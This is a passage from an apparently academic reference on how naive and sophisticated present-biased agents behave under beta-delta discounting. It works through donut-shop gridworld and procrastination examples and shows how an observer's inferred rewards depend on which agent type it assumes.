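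In the textbook's trajectories, the demonstrator enters the donut shop in one period and starts eating in the next. That delay would remove the temptation here, because β favours only immediate rewards. In this version, the demonstrator gets its reward as it enters the shop, as in the four-square corridor.

The example keeps the layout but simplifies the rewards:

- A donut is worth 6 at either store, and the café meal is worth x by the short route.
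- The detour avoids Donut North but lowers the value of the café meal by 2, to x − 2.
- β = 0.5 and δ = 1.
- No meal is immediate at the start. Donut South is slightly closer than Donut North, which matters only as a tie-breaker.

There is no noise, and the noodle shop is closed.

At the start, all the meals are in the naive demonstrator's future, so β halves the value of each and does not affect their order. Donut South is worth 3 and the café is worth x/2 by the short route. The demonstrator expects to follow through, so it sets out for the café if x is more than 6. It never considers the detour, because it expects to walk past Donut North without stopping. At Donut North's door, the donut is immediate and worth the full 6, while the café is still worth x/2, so the demonstrator eats the donut if x is less than 12.

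The sophisticated demonstrator starts with that last choice. If x is more than 12, it will resist the donut, so it takes the short route to the café. If x is less than 12, it will give in, so the short route is worth only 3, from the donut. Donut South offers the same 3 for a slightly shorter walk. The detour is worth (x − 2)/2, which is more than 3 if x is more than 8.

In the notation of the recursion, the two types assign different long-run values W to the square next to Donut North. The naive W is the larger of 6 and x. The sophisticated W is 6 if x is below 12 and x if it is above. Here are the resulting Q-values at the start for three values of x:

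| Value at the start | x = 7 | x = 10 | x = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut South | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detour | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Short route, naive | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Short route, sophisticated | 3 | 3 | 6.5 |

The types disagree only about the short route. When x = 7, the naive demonstrator takes it, and the sophisticated one goes to Donut South because of the tie-breaker. When x = 10, the sophisticated demonstrator takes the detour. When x = 13, both take the short route and reach the café.

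The next table gives the behaviour for every x except exact ties. It also includes a consistent demonstrator and a sophisticated one with the detour closed.

| Café meal | Consistent | Naive | Sophisticated | Sophisticated, detour closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 6 | Donut South | Donut South | Donut South | Donut South |
| 6 < x < 8 | Café, short route | Short route, then Donut North | Donut South | Donut South |
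| 8 < x < 12 | Café, short route | Short route, then Donut North | Café, detour | Donut South |
| x > 12 | Café, short route | Café, short route | Café, short route | Café, short route |

The last column matches Evans and colleagues' description of Beth. Without the longer route, she would go straight to the nearer donut store, unless the café was good enough for her to predict that she could resist.

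### Why foresight leads to both avoidance and early surrender

Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, gives the example of people who know that they will eat any cookies in the house. Such a person might stop buying them. The sophisticated demonstrator in the café example sometimes avoids temptation in a similar way, but at other times it heads for a donut straight away.

If x is between 6 and 12, the demonstrator would most like to reach the café by the short route, but it knows that it would stop at Donut North. Both responses come from this prediction. The short route would only be a longer walk to a donut, so the demonstrator chooses between giving up 2 units of utility to protect the café meal and having a donut now. It protects the café meal if the café is better than a donut by more than 2, and otherwise settles for the donut.

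Choosing Donut South early is not itself a lapse, because the store is still several moves away and present bias gives the donut no extra weight. If x = 11 and the detour is closed, the demonstrator at the start values the café at 5.5 and a donut at 3. It still goes to Donut South because it cannot rely on its later self to walk past the other store.

The sophisticated demonstrator would accept a café meal worth up to 5 less if someone locked the door of Donut North. The naive demonstrator would give up nothing, since it expects to walk past the open door anyway. An observer can't tell from a direct trip to Donut South alone whether the demonstrator prefers donuts or has given up on the café, and this ambiguity changes the posterior over rewards.

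The same reasoning works for other numbers. Suppose a donut is worth D, the detour lowers the café meal by c, and δ is still 1. The naive demonstrator ends up at Donut North if

D < x < D/β

and the sophisticated one takes the detour if

D + c < x < D/β

The second range exists only if c is less than D(1 − β)/β. With D = 6 and c = 2, β must be below 0.75. At β = 0.8, for example, the demonstrator never takes the detour, because it can resist the donut whenever x is above 7.5, and the detour is better than a donut only when x is above 8. When x is between 6 and 7.5, it goes to Donut South, and when x is above 7.5, it walks past Donut North to the café.

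A stronger bias makes the detour more common. At β = 0.25, the sophisticated demonstrator takes it for every x between 8 and 24. The lower limit stays at 8 because β cancels when both meals are in the future. A sophisticated demonstrator that never takes the detour may therefore be only mildly biased, in which case the only sign of its foresight is giving in to temptation early.

### Changing the map

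Foresight makes no difference on some maps, such as the corridor with its turnstile. The same is true when the demonstrator starts right next to Donut South, where a donut is immediate. Both types eat the donut if x is below 12 and walk to the café if x is above 12, because the naive demonstrator faces the choice before it can make its mistaken plan.

The types also behave alike if both Donut South and the detour are closed. With x below 12, the sophisticated demonstrator can only walk towards Donut North, where it will eat a donut as it predicted. The naive one follows the same path but doesn't expect to eat a donut. Evans and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that sophisticated demonstrators avoid tempting states when they can and otherwise choose inconsistently.

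The pattern doesn't depend on the simplified penalty of 2 for the detour. On the original map, the detour instead takes two extra moves, and with δ = 0.95, longer walks make every meal less attractive. The café meal has its full value x by either route, the donut is still worth 6, and β is still 0.5. The naive demonstrator then ends up at Donut North for x between about 7.0 and 13.3. The sophisticated one goes to Donut South for x up to about 7.8, takes the detour for x between about 7.8 and 13.3, and uses the short route above that.

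### Which type does better?

If x = 10 in the simplified example, a consistent demonstrator gets a meal worth 10, a sophisticated one gets 8 and a naive one gets 6, so foresight halves the loss from present bias. If x = 7, both present-biased types get a donut worth 6, and the sophisticated one only walks a little less.

According to the textbook, when commitment is possible, the present self does better by being sophisticated, but its future selves do better if it is naive. With x = 10, the self at the start values the meal at the end of the detour at 4 and the donut that the naive demonstrator will actually eat at 3. The naive demonstrator's later self gets 6 immediately on reaching Donut North. The sophisticated demonstrator's later self, halfway along the detour, is still waiting for a meal that it values at 4, so by its own present-biased standard it would rather have been naive.

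## How does each type schedule an unpleasant task?

At Donut North, the pleasure comes first and the drawback comes later. An unpleasant task reverses that order, so present bias leads to delay instead of indulgence. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the two cases using the same four numbers and beta-delta discounting with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. The demonstrator must act exactly once in four periods, choosing in each period whether to act or wait, and it cannot commit itself to a later date.

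### Four Saturdays

In the first case, the demonstrator must write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's movie. The cinema is showing a mediocre movie, then a good one, a great one and finally one with Johnny Depp, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The report brings the same later benefit whichever Saturday the demonstrator writes it, so only the value of the missed movie matters. The consistent demonstrator writes it on the first Saturday and misses the movie worth 3.

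A present-biased demonstrator feels the full cost of writing today but only half the cost of writing later:

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Waiting, as the naive type sees it | Waiting, as the sophisticated type sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (writes on 2) | 2.5 (writes on 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (writes on 3) | 6.5 (writes on 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (writes on 4) | 6.5 (writes on 4) |
| 4 | 13 | not possible | not possible |

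The naive demonstrator always expects to write on the next Saturday, which has the smallest loss of those remaining. Waiting looks better every week, so it ends up missing the Depp movie. The sophisticated demonstrator works backwards. It would wait on the third Saturday, because a discounted loss of 6.5 is smaller than an immediate loss of 8. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean writing on the fourth, so it writes on the second, for a loss of 5. Because it can predict this, it sees the mediocre movie on the first Saturday.

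In the second case, the demonstrator has a coupon for one of the same four movies and no other way to pay. The values 3, 5, 8 and 13 are now immediate rewards, and the consistent demonstrator waits for the 13.

| Saturday | Value of going now | Waiting, as the naive type sees it | Waiting, as the sophisticated type sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (goes on 4) | 2.5 (goes on 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (goes on 4) | 4 (goes on 3) |
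| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (goes on 4) | 6.5 (goes on 4) |
| 4 | 13 | not possible | not possible |

The naive demonstrator plans to wait for the Depp movie, but on the third Saturday it sees the great movie instead. The sophisticated demonstrator foresees that it would do the same if it waited that long. It also foresees that on the second Saturday it would rather see the good movie than wait for the great one. On the first Saturday it would rather see the mediocre movie than wait for the good one, so it uses the coupon then.

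### Why foresight reduces delay but hastens indulgence

The direct effect of foresight is to make waiting less attractive, whether the costs or the rewards are immediate. The naive demonstrator assumes that if it waits, it will act on the best remaining date. The sophisticated demonstrator predicts the date on which it will actually act, which is at best equally good. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, with a single task, the sophisticated type never acts later than the naive one in either case.

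When costs are immediate, present bias delays the task, and the sophisticated type's foresight offsets some of that delay by leading it to act sooner. When rewards are immediate, present bias already leads both types to act earlier, and foresight leads the sophisticated type to act earlier still.

Foresight can also lead a demonstrator to act too early. In another of their examples, the demonstrator must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, while the televised sports it would miss are worth 3, 8 and 13, respectively. The consistent demonstrator writes on Saturday, for a net value of 10. With β = 1/2, the sophisticated demonstrator knows that it would put the work off on Saturday and write on Sunday, for a net value of 5. On Friday night, it halves that value to 2.5. It also halves the later reward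 for writing on Friday, but not the value of the sports it would miss that night, which gives 6 − 3 = 3. It therefore writes on Friday, earlier than the consistent demonstrator, even though it has a present bias and must give up the sports before it gets the reward.

The result that the sophisticated type acts sooner depends on there being only one task. Suppose the demonstrator can see movies worth 6, 11 and 21 in periods 1, 2 and 3, again with β = 1/2. If it must see exactly one, the sophisticated type goes in period 1 and the naive type in period 2. If it must see two, the naive type plans to go in periods 1 and 3 but ends up going in periods 1 and 2. The sophisticated type skips the first movie because it knows that if it went, it would also go in period 2 and miss the best movie. Waiting commits it to going in periods 2 and 3, as the consistent type does.

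### Moving the deadline

A longer deadline can make a sophisticated demonstrator act sooner. Sarver sets β = 1/2 and lets the cost of a compulsory task grow by half each period. Putting the task off for one period multiplies the felt cost by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the demonstrator prefers to wait. Putting it off for two periods multiplies the cost by 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125, so it prefers to act now. The sophisticated demonstrator knows it would have to act in the last period, so it would wait in the second-to-last, act in the one before that, and keep alternating back to period 1. It therefore acts in period 2 if the number of periods is even and in period 1 if it is odd. The naive demonstrator always acts in the last period.

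Sarver calls this alternating pattern strange and potentially unrealistic. He attributes it partly to the solution concept and partly to the fixed horizon and the absence of uncertainty. He points to later work by Carroll and colleagues, who add uncertainty and remove the horizon, and find that people follow a steady threshold instead.

Greater awareness of future impatience also doesn't move the writing date steadily in one direction. In the report example, a partially naive demonstrator with a true β of 0.5 writes on the last Saturday, like the naive type, if it expects its later selves to have a β of 0.625 or more. If it expects less than about 0.615, it writes on the second Saturday, like the sophisticated type. Between those values, it writes on the first Saturday, because it expects that it would otherwise wait on the second and write on the third, at a felt cost of 4 rather than 3.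 It therefore behaves like a consistent demonstrator even though its forecast is wrong.

### A task that may never get done

Unlike the report, many unpleasant tasks are optional. *Now or Later?* (Crawford, 2014) gives the example of exercise with an immediate disutility of 6 and later benefits of 8, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Today, the person values exercising now at −2 and exercising tomorrow at 1, so they decline today and, without a commitment, decline again tomorrow.

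Crawford's benefit stays the same however long the person waits, but the following invented example adds a penalty for lateness. The demonstrator can do a task on any one of five days, or leave it undone for a value of 0. Doing the task gives an immediate utility of −4 and a later benefit. That benefit is b if the task is done on day 1 and falls by 1.5 with each day of delay, to b − 6 on day 5. Again β = 0.5 and δ = 1. There is no noise, and an indifferent demonstrator does the task.

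| Benefit b | Consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Never | Never | Never |
| 4 to 8 | Day 1 | Never | Never |
| 8 to 9.5 | Day 1 | Never | Day 1 |
| 9.5 to 11 | Day 1 | Never | Day 2 |
| 11 to 12.5 | Day 1 | Never | Day 3 |
| 12.5 to 14 | Day 1 | Never | Day 1 |
| 14 and above | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 2 |

The consistent demonstrator has no reason to wait, because the effort stays the same and the benefit shrinks. It acts on day 1 if b is more than 4.

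Putting the task off until tomorrow cuts the naive demonstrator's felt effort from 4 to 2 and its felt benefit by only 0.75, so it waits on each of the first four days. On day 5 it can no longer wait. It halves the remaining benefit, b − 6, and compares the result with the effort of 4, so it acts only if b is at least 14. If b = 12, it plans on each of the first four days to do the task the next day, then gives up on the fifth.

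Working out the sophisticated demonstrator's schedule requires backward induction. The next table shows how the demonstrator values acting and waiting, in that order, on each day. Bold marks the days on which it would act if it had not yet done the task.

| b | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.5 / 0 | −1.25 / 0 | −2 / 0 | −2.75 / 0 | −3.5 / 0 | Never |
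| 9 | **0.5 / 0** | −0.25 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −1.75 / 0 | −2.5 / 0 | Day 1 |
| 10 | 1 / 2.25 | **0.25 / 0** | −0.5 / 0 | −1.25 / 0 | −2 / 0 | Day 2 |
| 12 | 2 / 2.5 | 1.25 / 2.5 | **0.5 / 0** | −0.25 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Day 3 |
| 13 | **2.5 / 2.25** | 1.75 / 2.25 | 1 / 2.25 | **0.25 / 0** | −0.5 / 0 | Day 1 |
| 15 | 3.5 / 4.75 | **2.75 / 2.5** | 2 / 2.5 | 1.25 / 2.5 | **0.5 / 0** | Day 2 |

With b = 13, we can work backward from day 5, when the benefit has fallen to 7. Half of that does not cover the effort of 4, so the demonstrator would give up. On day 4 the benefit is 8.5. Acting is worth 4.25 − 4 = 0.25, and waiting means never doing the task, so it would act. On day 3, acting is worth 5 − 4 = 1, but leaving the task to day 4 is worth (8.5 − 4)/2 = 2.25, so it would wait. It would also wait on day 2. On day 1, acting is worth 6.5 − 4 = 2.5, which is more than the 2.25 from leaving the task to day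 4, so it does the task immediately.

### Why a larger benefit can mean a later date

The sophisticated demonstrator acts on day 1 when b = 9, waits until day 3 when b = 12, and acts on day 1 again when b = 13.

A larger benefit makes the task more worthwhile, but it also makes later selves more willing to do it. At b = 9, the day-1 self knows that no later self would do the task, so it has to act or lose the benefit. At b = 12, the day-3 self would do the task, so the day-1 self can leave it to that self.

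Postponing the task saves 2 in felt effort but loses 0.75 for each day of delay, so the demonstrator prefers a delay of one or two days to acting now, but prefers acting now to a delay of three days. The last day on which it would act rather than give up is the last day on which the benefit is at least 8. It would also act three days before that day, six days before, and so on. If the last such day is day 3, it waits until then, but if it is day 4, it acts on day 1. Without the five-day limit, the day on which it acts would cycle through days 1, 2 and 3 as b increased, moving one step for every extra 1.5 of benefit.

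A sophisticated demonstrator who completes the task on day 1 could therefore have a value of b in either of two separate ranges, which affects the posterior over b.

A larger benefit can even stop a sophisticated demonstrator from acting at all. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) gives an example that amounts to a two-stage project with β = 1/2. The first stage takes 3 units of effort. The second takes 3 if the demonstrator does it straight away and 5 if the demonstrator delays it once. The reward comes some time after the project is finished.

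- If the reward is 9, the demonstrator would not pay 5 at the last opportunity, because the reward feels like 4.5. It therefore does the second stage straight away. From the start, the whole project feels like 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so it goes ahead.
- If the reward is 10, the demonstrator would pay 5 at the last opportunity, and it would use this chance to put the second stage off. The project now feels like 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 from the start, while the reward feels like 5. It never begins.
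- If the reward is 11, it begins, puts off the second stage and finishes.

Kleinberg and colleagues also construct larger projects in which the rewards that get the demonstrator to act form many separate intervals. The number of intervals can grow exponentially with the size of the project.

### Starting and not finishing

In a project with several stages, the naive demonstrator can complete the first stage and then quit, as it did with the gym membership. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) gives an example with β = 1/2 in which the first stage costs 1, the second costs 4 and finishing brings a reward of 7. The naive demonstrator begins because it discounts the second cost and the reward by half, which makes the total cost 3 and the reward 3.5. It quits at the second stage, when the cost of 4 is immediate and the reward is still discounted to 3.5. Kleinberg and colleagues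 point out that, when costs and rewards are known, a sophisticated demonstrator never starts on a path that it will later abandon.

The naive demonstrator can also fail to finish a project without ever deciding to quit. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) studies two-stage projects with no deadline, where finishing brings a benefit in every later period. The demonstrator may do the first stage, then keep planning to do the second one tomorrow and never do it.

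One paper finds that people are most likely to get stuck at the most unpleasant stage of a task. A naive person may never start if that stage comes first. If it comes second, they may start but never finish, wasting the effort they put into the first stage.

One of their examples is a project that takes 12 hours of work over two days, with no more than 8 hours on either day. To see the effect of the split, suppose that each hour costs 1, the finished project brings 6.5 a day forever, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. These four assumptions are not from the paper. A naive demonstrator then finishes the second stage only if

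(1 − βδ) × cost of the second stage ≤ βδ × daily benefit

which here means a second stage of at most about 6.4 hours. The condition for starting is almost the same, but with the cost of the first stage on the left.

| Hours on each day | Naive demonstrator |
|---|---|
| 6, then 6 | Starts and finishes |
| 8, then 4 | Never starts |
| 4, then 8 | Starts and never finishes |

The naive demonstrator never does the last 8 hours of work, even though the benefits are worth more than 600 at the moment of finishing. A sophisticated demonstrator in the same position would put those hours off by at most a day, because it would rather do them now than two days from now.

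If the naive demonstrator can choose how to split the work, it picks the worst of the three options. On the first day, 4 hours now and 8 tomorrow feels like about 8 hours of work, while the even split feels like 9 and the third split feels like 10. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that people prone to procrastinate tend to choose the arrangement that makes them likely to start and not finish.

An outside deadline can help, as in Kleinberg and Oren's example of a student who must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Passing the course is worth 16, and β is 1/2. The naive student does nothing in the first week and plans to do one project in each of the others. In the second week, doing one project now and one later feels like 4 + 2 = 6, but doing both in the last week feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the student waits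 again. In the last week, the effort of 9 exceeds the reward, which feels like 8, and the student drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the student completes both.

By the same arithmetic, a sophisticated student wouldn't need the deadline. They know they would drop out if they left both projects to the last week, so they do one in the second week and one in the third, which is also the way to pass that takes the least total effort.

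The right deadline or restriction is harder to find for a naive demonstrator than for a sophisticated one. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the smallest set of options that gets a sophisticated demonstrator to the goal is always a single path, and an algorithm can find one quickly. A naive demonstrator may need extra options that it will never use, because it keeps going only while it believes there is an easier route. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) proves that choosing which options to remove for a naive demonstrator is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every project.

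### How costly each type's behaviour can be

Kleinberg and Oren represent any such project as a *task graph*, whose nodes are stages of progress and whose arrows have costs. The demonstrator must get from a start node to a goal without returning to a node. The model uses beta-delta discounting with δ = 1. The *cost ratio* is the total cost of the route the demonstrator takes divided by the cost of the lowest-cost route.

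A small graph in the magazine version of *Time-Inconsistent Planning* illustrates the cost ratio. One route has three steps costing 16, 2 and 2, for a total of 20. The other starts with a step costing 8, then offers two branches, one costing 8 and 8 and the other 2 and 16. With β = 1/2, the naive demonstrator plans to take 8, 8 and 8, which feels like 16, while the cheapest route feels like 18. After the first step, it switches to the branch costing 2 and 16, which now feels like 10 rather than 12. Its total cost is 26, for a cost ratio of 1.3. A sophisticated demonstrator foresees the switch but takes the same path, because 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 is still less than 18.

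The naive type can do much worse than the sophisticated type. The standard example comes from a story by George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a parcel. Suppose the effort needed to finish a task grows by a factor below 1/β each time the demonstrator waits. Finishing one period later always looks better than finishing now, so the naive demonstrator waits until the last period. In Sarver's ten-period version, the naive demonstrator expends about 38 times the minimum effort, and the sophisticated demonstrator expends 1.5 times the minimum.

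A naive demonstrator with even a slight present bias (β = 0.9) will keep putting off a task that becomes 10% more unpleasant each period. If the demonstrator can wait 50 times, the task will be 117 times as unpleasant when it is finally done.

Kleinberg and Oren prove that a naive demonstrator's cost ratio can grow exponentially with the size of the graph only if the graph contains a large copy of Akerlof's structure, a chain of states that each have their own path to the goal. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* confirms their conjecture that this is the worst structure.

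Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated demonstrator never pays more than 1/β times the lowest cost, however large the graph. Suppose the demonstrator takes a step that costs c and leads to further costs of C, when the first step of the cheapest route costs c\* and is followed by further costs of C\* if it keeps to that route. If it took that first step, its later selves might leave the cheapest route, and its actual further costs would be some amount A. Since it prefers its own choice,

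c + βC ≤ c\* + βA

The proof works backwards from the goal, so the result already holds for the later nodes, and A is at most C\*/β. The right-hand side is then at most c\* + C\*, the lowest possible total. The left-hand side is at least β(c + C), so the total c + C is at most 1/β times the lowest total. The proof fails for a naive demonstrator, who compares options using C\*, the total they expect to incur later, when their later selves may incur far more.

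O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the sophisticated type always does at least as well as the naive type on a single task whose effort is immediate. But Kleinberg and colleagues construct a graph where it does worse, even though its worst case is bounded. In one version with β = 1/2, the demonstrator can do 10 units of work now and finish with 1 more, or with 1.9 more if it puts off the last step. Alternatively, it can do nothing now and 21.8 units later. The naive demonstrator expects to do 10 units and then 1, which feels like 10.5, while the alternative feels like 10.9. It takes the first option, puts off the last step and does 11.9 units in total. The sophisticated demonstrator knows that it would put off the last step, so the first option feels like 10.95. It chooses the alternative and does 21.8 units.

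When the demonstrator is collecting rewards instead of doing an unpleasant task, the sophisticated type has the worse worst case. The naive type always gets at least β times the highest possible total, while the sophisticated type may get an exponentially small share of that total, for the same reason that it used the coupon on the mediocre movie. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that some uncertainty about future behaviour might weaken this unravelling. They also consider whether naive people would eventually learn that they procrastinate, but note that people often fail to apply a general lesson about themselves to the project at hand.

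These results are for the worst graphs, and Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how the types compare on typical ones. Their bound also requires that the demonstrator not underestimate its bias. A demonstrator that overestimates its bias, expecting a later β lower than the true one, has a cost ratio of at most 1 divided by the β it expects, but one that underestimates its bias even slightly can have an exponential cost ratio, like the fully naive type.

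On any one graph, the values of β that lead a naive demonstrator to take a given path form a single interval, but this need not hold for a sophisticated demonstrator. Kleinberg and colleagues give a graph with one route that costs 3 and then 2, and another that costs 1 and then 5, where the demonstrator could put off the 5 and face a later cost of 49 instead. A demonstrator with no bias (β = 1) takes the first route, which totals 5. At β = 0.5, a sophisticated demonstrator takes the second, because with later costs halved, 1 + 2.5 is less than 3 + 1. At β = 0.1, it knows that it would put off the 5 and end up with the 49, so it takes the first route.

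## How do the inferred rewards differ between the two types?

The tables for the café map and the five-day task show what behaviour follows from a given reward. An observer has to read them in reverse, from the demonstrator's behaviour to the rewards that could have produced it.

Suppose the observer knows that β = 0.5 and δ = 1 and that the demonstrator makes no random slips. Before watching, the observer considers every value of the unknown reward from 0 to 20 equally likely. Using Bayes' rule, the observer then eliminates the values that would have led to different behaviour, and those that remain are still equally likely. The posteriors for both examples are original to this reference.

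### What the route implies about the café

A donut is worth 6, and the café meal is worth x by the short route or x − 2 by the detour. The demonstrator "prefers the café" if x is more than 6. These are the values of x that could have led to each route:

| Demonstration | Consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to Donut South | x < 6 | x < 6 | x < 8 |
| Short route, then Donut North | Impossible | 6 < x < 12 | Impossible |
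| Detour to the café | Impossible | Impossible | 8 < x < 12 |
| Short route to the café | x > 6 | x > 12 | x > 12 |

If a naive demonstrator goes straight to Donut South, x must be below 6, because with any higher value it would have set out for the café, expecting to get there. The observer is therefore certain that it does not prefer the café.

If the demonstrator is sophisticated, x could be anything up to 8. A quarter of that range is above 6, so there is a 0.25 probability that the demonstrator prefers the café but has given up on reaching it. With the detour closed, x could be anything up to 12, and the probability rises to 0.5.

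An observer who is unsure of the type can infer it along with the rewards. Suppose the two types are equally likely beforehand. A naive demonstrator goes straight to Donut South for 6 of the 20 units of x, and a sophisticated one for 8. The posterior probability of the sophisticated type is 8/(6 + 8), or 0.57, and the probability that the demonstrator prefers the café is 0.57 × 0.25, or 0.14. With the detour closed, these probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. The upper limit of 20 cancels out of these ratios, so a higher limit would give the same results.

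Only a naive demonstrator eats at Donut North, and only if x is between 6 and 12, so an observer who sees this concludes that the demonstrator prefers the café. Evans and colleagues found a similar range with their hyperbolic model, in which the café has to be better than the donut but not too much better.

The detour also puts an upper limit of 12 on x, because a demonstrator with a higher x would expect to walk past Donut North and wouldn't need the detour. The detour is therefore not evidence of an especially strong preference for the café.

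Reaching the café by the short route is stronger evidence of a high x if the demonstrator is present-biased. Such a demonstrator has turned down an immediate donut for a meal that it discounts by half, so x must be more than 12. The average of the remaining values is 16, compared with 13 for a consistent demonstrator. Naive and sophisticated demonstrators take this route for the same values of x, so observing it doesn't help tell them apart.

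### What an unfinished task implies

In the five-day example, the task takes 4 units of effort and brings a later benefit of b, which falls by 1.5 for each day of delay. The task is "worth doing" if b is more than 4, the threshold above which a consistent demonstrator would do it on day 1.

| Demonstration | Consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never does the task | b < 4 | b < 14 | b < 8 |
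| Does it on day 1 | b > 4 | Impossible | 8 to 9.5, or 12.5 to 14 |
| Does it on day 2 | Impossible | Impossible | 9.5 to 11, or above 14 |
| Does it on day 3 | Impossible | Impossible | 11 to 12.5 |
| Does it on day 4 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Does it on day 5 | Impossible | b > 14 | Impossible |

If the demonstrator doesn't do the task on any of the five days, an observer infers that the probability it was worth doing to the demonstrator is 0 under the consistent model, 10/14 (0.71) under the naive model, and 4/8 (0.5) under the sophisticated model.

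In the café example, the sophisticated model left more room for a hidden preference, because only a demonstrator who foresees a lapse would give up on the café at the start. In this example, the naive model leaves more room, because a naive demonstrator keeps putting off a task with a benefit between 8 and 14, while a sophisticated one would do it early enough. An observer therefore can't correct for assuming the wrong type by always adjusting the inferred reward in the same direction.

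The models also differ in what the observer learns along the way. Here is the probability that the task is worth doing, updated after each day on which the demonstrator leaves it undone:

| Days without work | Consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

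A naive demonstrator waits on each of the first four days whatever the benefit b, so only its choice on the last day gives information about b. If a sophisticated demonstrator waits on day 1, that already rules out the two ranges of b in which it would have acted that day. Waiting on days 2 and 3 rules out other ranges.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar example in a post on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring rewards from behaviour. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. One observer assumes that she plans optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise, and after she has waited six days, is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. A second observer, who also allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident of this.

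If the demonstrator in the five-day task acts on day 5, it must be naive, and b must be at least 14. The remaining possible values of b average 17, so the naive demonstrator who acts latest values the task most.

Completion on day 2 means that the demonstrator is sophisticated, but it leaves two separate ranges for b. The probability is 0.2 that b is between 9.5 and 11, and 0.8 that it is between 14 and 20. Unlike the probabilities for the unfinished task, these depend on the upper limit of the prior. If b could be as high as 30, the upper range would have a probability of 0.91.

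A posterior in separate pieces is hard to summarize with a single number, because its average can be a value that the demonstration ruled out. For example, when a sophisticated demonstrator acts on day 1, the remaining values of b average 11, but a demonstrator with b = 11 would have acted on day 3.

### How noise blurs the ranges

None of the three types would do the task on day 4, whatever the value of b. If someone did, an observer using these noise-free models would have no posterior, because every explanation would have a likelihood of zero. Softmax noise solves this by giving every sequence of actions a nonzero probability.

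The next calculation adds noise with α = 2 to each day's choice. By Skalse and Abate's convention, the demonstrator doesn't anticipate that its later choices will be noisy. Without noise, a sophisticated demonstrator's behavior changes abruptly at b = 8, so it always leaves the task undone if b = 7 and never leaves it undone if b = 9. With noise, the change is gradual, and the demonstrator leaves the task undone 66% of the time if b = 7 and 14% of the time if b = 9.

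The following posteriors are for a demonstrator who never does the task:

| | Consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on b without noise | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Probability that b is above that limit, α = 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Probability that the task was worth doing, no noise | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the task was worth doing, α = 2 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

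Under the consistent model, the observer is now almost certain, rather than certain, that the task wasn't worth doing. Under the naive model, the probability that it was worth doing falls slightly. When the benefit is large, the demonstrator now has about an 8% chance each day of doing the task by accident, so five days without doing it are mild evidence of a smaller benefit. Under the sophisticated model, the probability hardly changes, because benefits just below 8 become less likely while benefits above 8 become possible, and these effects nearly cancel.

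This amount of noise barely changes the comparison between the types, but more noise would change it more. At α = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random, so its behaviour carries no information and the probability goes back to 0.8 under every model.

An observer who also has to infer α can learn almost nothing about the reward from behaviour that the assumed type rarely produces. Suppose the observer assumes a consistent demonstrator and sees it act on day 5. With α = 2, no value of b gives four days of waiting followed by work a probability above about 5 in a million, whereas with α = 0 the probability is 1 in 32. The observer will therefore conclude that the demonstrator chooses more or less at random, which makes its choices useless as evidence about b.

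In Steinhardt and Evans's example, when Alice did the task on the last day, the observer who assumed optimal planning attributed her whole sequence of actions to high noise. That observer's estimate of the reward then jumped back to roughly where it had been before the first day.

### A prediction that goes wrong

A wrong assumption about the demonstrator's type may not show up when the observer explains past behaviour. Each of the three models can perfectly fit a demonstrator who never does a task, as long as b is low enough. The problem appears when the observer uses the inferred reward to predict the demonstrator's behaviour in a new situation.

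Suppose the demonstrator is naive, has b = 12 and has let all five days pass without doing the task. An employer then offers the same task again for one day only. The demonstrator can no longer wait, so it compares a felt benefit of 6 with an effort of 4 and does the task.

An observer who assumed the demonstrator was sophisticated would have inferred a benefit below 8. A present-biased person would discount that to less than 4 and turn the task down even with no chance to procrastinate, so this observer predicts with certainty that the one-day offer will fail. An observer who assumed a consistent demonstrator would have inferred a benefit below 4 and would make the same prediction. Under the correct, naive model, the benefit could be anywhere up to 14 and the demonstrator accepts if it is at least 8, so the chance of success is 6/14, or 0.43. Both mistaken observers would advise the employer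 against the one-day offer, which is the only change that would work.

The opposite mistake, treating a sophisticated demonstrator as naive, leads to a wrong prediction on the café map. With the detour closed, a sophisticated demonstrator with x = 11 goes to Donut South. An observer who thinks it is naive infers that x is below 6. If a delivery service then lets people order lunch in the morning, this observer is sure that the demonstrator will order a donut. Instead it orders the café meal, because it no longer has to walk past Donut North to get it. An observer using the sophisticated model would have thought the two orders equally likely.

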